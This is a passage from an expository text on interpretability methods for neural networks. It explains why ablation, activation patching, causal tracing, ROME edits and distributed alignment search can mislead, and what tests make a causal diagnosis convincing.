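*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that when one component is ablated, the others mostly carry on as before, although the word "repair" suggests that they react to the damage. Suppose component A adds 4 to a logit and a later component B always subtracts half of whatever A adds. Together they contribute 2. Ablating A removes both its 4 and B's −2, so the logit falls by only 2. B seems to have compensated for the loss of A, but it is still subtracting half of whatever A adds.

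The researchers tested this on four language models that had to say whether a statement was true. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact; for example, one might be true and the other false. In each model, one or two units carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these units from their values on one statement to their values on its partner, and recorded how much each of 81 later components contributed at every step.

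Of the 81 components, 68 had contributions that clearly changed with the main units' signal, roughly linearly, and 52 of these worked against the signal. If a component had switched on only after a loss of signal, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths also predicted those at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

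This is a good explanation of self-repair on this task, but I doubt it covers every case. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tried only one kind of question on these four models and chose components whose output was already related to words like "true" and "false". On the GPT-2 name task, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow a straight line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) supports part of the argument by showing that, as ten heads were removed from another model one by one, heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so.

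Later layers will compensate in the same way if a researcher zeroes all of a unit's outgoing weights instead of its activation. If a strange answer survives either change, the unit may still have helped produce it.

### The replacement value matters

An ablation replaces a component's original activation with another value, and an unusual value can itself disrupt the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant component of a transformer can give later components inputs they don't normally receive, because the components share the residual stream. Using the average activation as the replacement is less likely to do this.

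Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu give a formula that shows how badly zero can behave. If a unit has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is halfway between them, then replacing its value with v leaves a signal of strength

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A signal strength λ of 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal, and −1 turns it into the signal for the other statement in the pair. Suppose the unit's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, which is twice the signal for "false". Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = 2, which doubles the existing signal. Neither change removes the signal. Setting the unit to 2, its average over both statements, would remove it in both cases.

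The effect of replacing a unit's activation with zero (zero ablation) rather than its average (mean ablation) depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on units that language models use for grammar. The resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models had average activations very close to zero, so both methods inserted almost the same value. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero. Checking the average activation first is therefore an easy way to see whether zero is a reasonable choice.

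Zero is a more natural value for a weight than for an activation. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), setting damaged weights to zero gave very similar results to setting them to the average of their matrix, because those averages were tiny. But zeroing weights still isn't safe, because the next layer can receive unusual inputs.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance. Any remaining harm must come from the lost information, since no other constant would do better. This is a sensible way to measure a component's general importance, but it is less suitable for explaining a wrong answer, because a constant chosen to improve performance might correct the answer for an unrelated reason.

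Researchers also differ on whether they ablate whole components or single connections, which tokens they intervene at, and whether they remove a component or restore it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six such choices, and each study it compares differs from all the others in at least one. A claim that "ablating this head has no effect" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which choices were made.

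### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Copying activations from a real run avoids arbitrary values, but it can still create a combination the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two units always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and that one run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second unit's value from the second run into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

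Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced activations unlike the network's usual ones. Many of these unusual activations are harmless because they do not affect later layers. Others trigger parts of the network that ordinary inputs never reach, and can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network does not normally use. The researchers reduced unusual activations by penalising them when training an intervention. They present this as a first step, since the penalty applies to harmless and harmful activations alike.

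### A good place to edit isn't always where the fact is

Suppose a language model says that the Space Needle is in Rome. A natural plan is to find where the model stores this fact and edit the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the location helps, using a standard method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
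2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the subject and run the model again. The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the saved activations from a few neighbouring layers at one token. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

The experiment traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already knew. The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer instead. If location mattered, the edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact.

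Causal tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

Those percentages are a little less striking than they seem, because ROME was over 96% successful at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, other measures of success and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The best results came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which they edited the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

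Information may build up over many layers, so an edit in one layer could override what the others contribute. Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present, while editing shows where a change can control the answer. Sun and colleagues' weight patching similarly distinguished between heads that carry a signal and units where training had stored the ability. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights caused the original answer, unless the same edit fails elsewhere in the network.

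### Patches that work by another route

Researchers often patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component. A popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction that produces the desired change in the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the learned direction can produce this change even if the network doesn't use that direction.

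Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but the patch works by taking the difference between the two runs from h₁, which does not affect the output, and using it to switch on h₂.

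They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the two-name task, where they looked for a signal about which name comes first. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Patching that entire MLP had an effect of −8%, slightly the wrong way, on a scale where 100% removes the model's preference for the correct name. Patching one learned direction within it had an effect of 46.7%, which fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of that direction that the next weights map to zero. A direction learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, going from 140.7% to 127.5%.

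The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit could therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that h₃, the unit that really carries the signal in the example, fails the same test, because removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases.

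The reply shows that a drop on this test can't prove a direction is misleading. The low rate of changed answers is less of a problem for Makelov and colleagues, since several components may each supply part of a signal. Their comparison with the whole MLP is also harder to dismiss. If patching the whole layer moves the answer slightly the wrong way, it is odd to attribute much of the model's normal behaviour to one direction in that layer.

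In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check by proving that when an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit example, patching the whole activation raises the output by 4. The misleading direction and h₃ each contribute 4, and the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0), contributes −4. This −4 cancels the misleading direction's effect when the whole activation is patched, but not when the misleading direction is patched alone.

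A learned part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has an opposing effect. On one published benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding the largest possible change, most of the excess disappeared. This check would still miss the misleading direction in the three-unit example, because that direction has the same effect as the whole.

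Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily these mistakes go unnoticed. They added hidden pathways to four language models that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. Switching these pathways off showed which successful patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of its successes when those pathways involved visibly abnormal units.

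On the same task, measuring how far a patched activation lies from its nearest natural neighbours was worse than guessing at identifying misleading patches, because these were often closer to natural activations than the sound patches were. A better test restricts the later units to their normal ranges and checks whether the answer stays the same. This test worked well when individual units went outside those ranges, but not reliably when only their combination was unusual.

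In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on later units outside their normal ranges. This is reassuring, although the check can't detect unusual combinations of normal values. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range units when Liu and Chen deliberately kept DAS away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Investigators who search hard enough for a direction that changes an answer may therefore find one that doesn't carry the real signal.

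### Several circuits can fit

Even sound interventions may support more than one explanation. If y is the larger of h₁ and h₂, and both units copy the same positive input, a circuit containing either unit alone reproduces the output perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can match a network's behaviour with zero error, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms can also pass the same patching tests perfectly.

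Training can also produce different circuits for the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that all learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So, as with heatmaps, a circuit found in one network may not apply to another with the same accuracy.

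*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that changing the inputs used to search for a circuit can produce circuits with different components that still implement the same computation. A circuit may also be too general to explain much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components share many MLP blocks across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single units are more specific to a task, but vary from one example to the next.

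An investigator may not need to choose between two circuits that make the same predictions on every relevant input. Otherwise, the next test should use an input on which their predictions differ.

### What a convincing diagnosis needs

An investigator who thinks that certain units caused a wrong answer should first repeat the intervention on random units, as the parameter saliency work did by zeroing random filters. In the grammar study, mean ablation of the chosen units reduced accuracy by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units reduced it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with which units were chosen. The difference was much clearer in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its maths performance by about 41%, compared with 6% for five random heads. Random units may be too easy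 a comparison if they are normally inactive, which is why Gong and colleagues used control heads that caused similar damage.

The investigator should change the units by several amounts. If reducing a watermark signal by a quarter, a half and three quarters steadily lowers the horse logit, the signal probably contributes to it. If the logit changes only at an extreme value, the intervention may have broken something else. It is better to measure the logits than the label, which can switch suddenly because it depends on which logit is largest.

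Removing the suspected units can leave the output unchanged if backup units take over, so the investigator should also try restoring them. For a wrong answer, this means copying the suspected units' activations from the run that went wrong into a similar run that went right, and checking whether the error appears.

These tests should include inputs that weren't used to choose the units. For the horse photograph, they should include other horses with and without watermarks, and watermarks on other objects. A unit that matters for all of these inputs may be like the transistors that every game needed, while one that matters for a single photograph may be like the supposed Donkey Kong transistors.

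The most demanding test of an explanation is to use it to predict errors before seeing them. In the toy network with a "car" label, a car photograph has a car logit of 4, and a watermark of strength x₂ gives it a horse logit of 6x₂. If the explanation is right, the network will call a car a horse whenever the watermark's strength is above two thirds. It should get a car right at 0.5 and wrong at 0.8, and removing the watermark unit should correct the error at 0.8. An edit that happened to flip one answer would give no reason to expect that threshold.

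None of these intervention studies predicts new errors in this way. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu came closest by predicting how components would respond to signals of a new strength, but they used only statements that the models had judged correctly.
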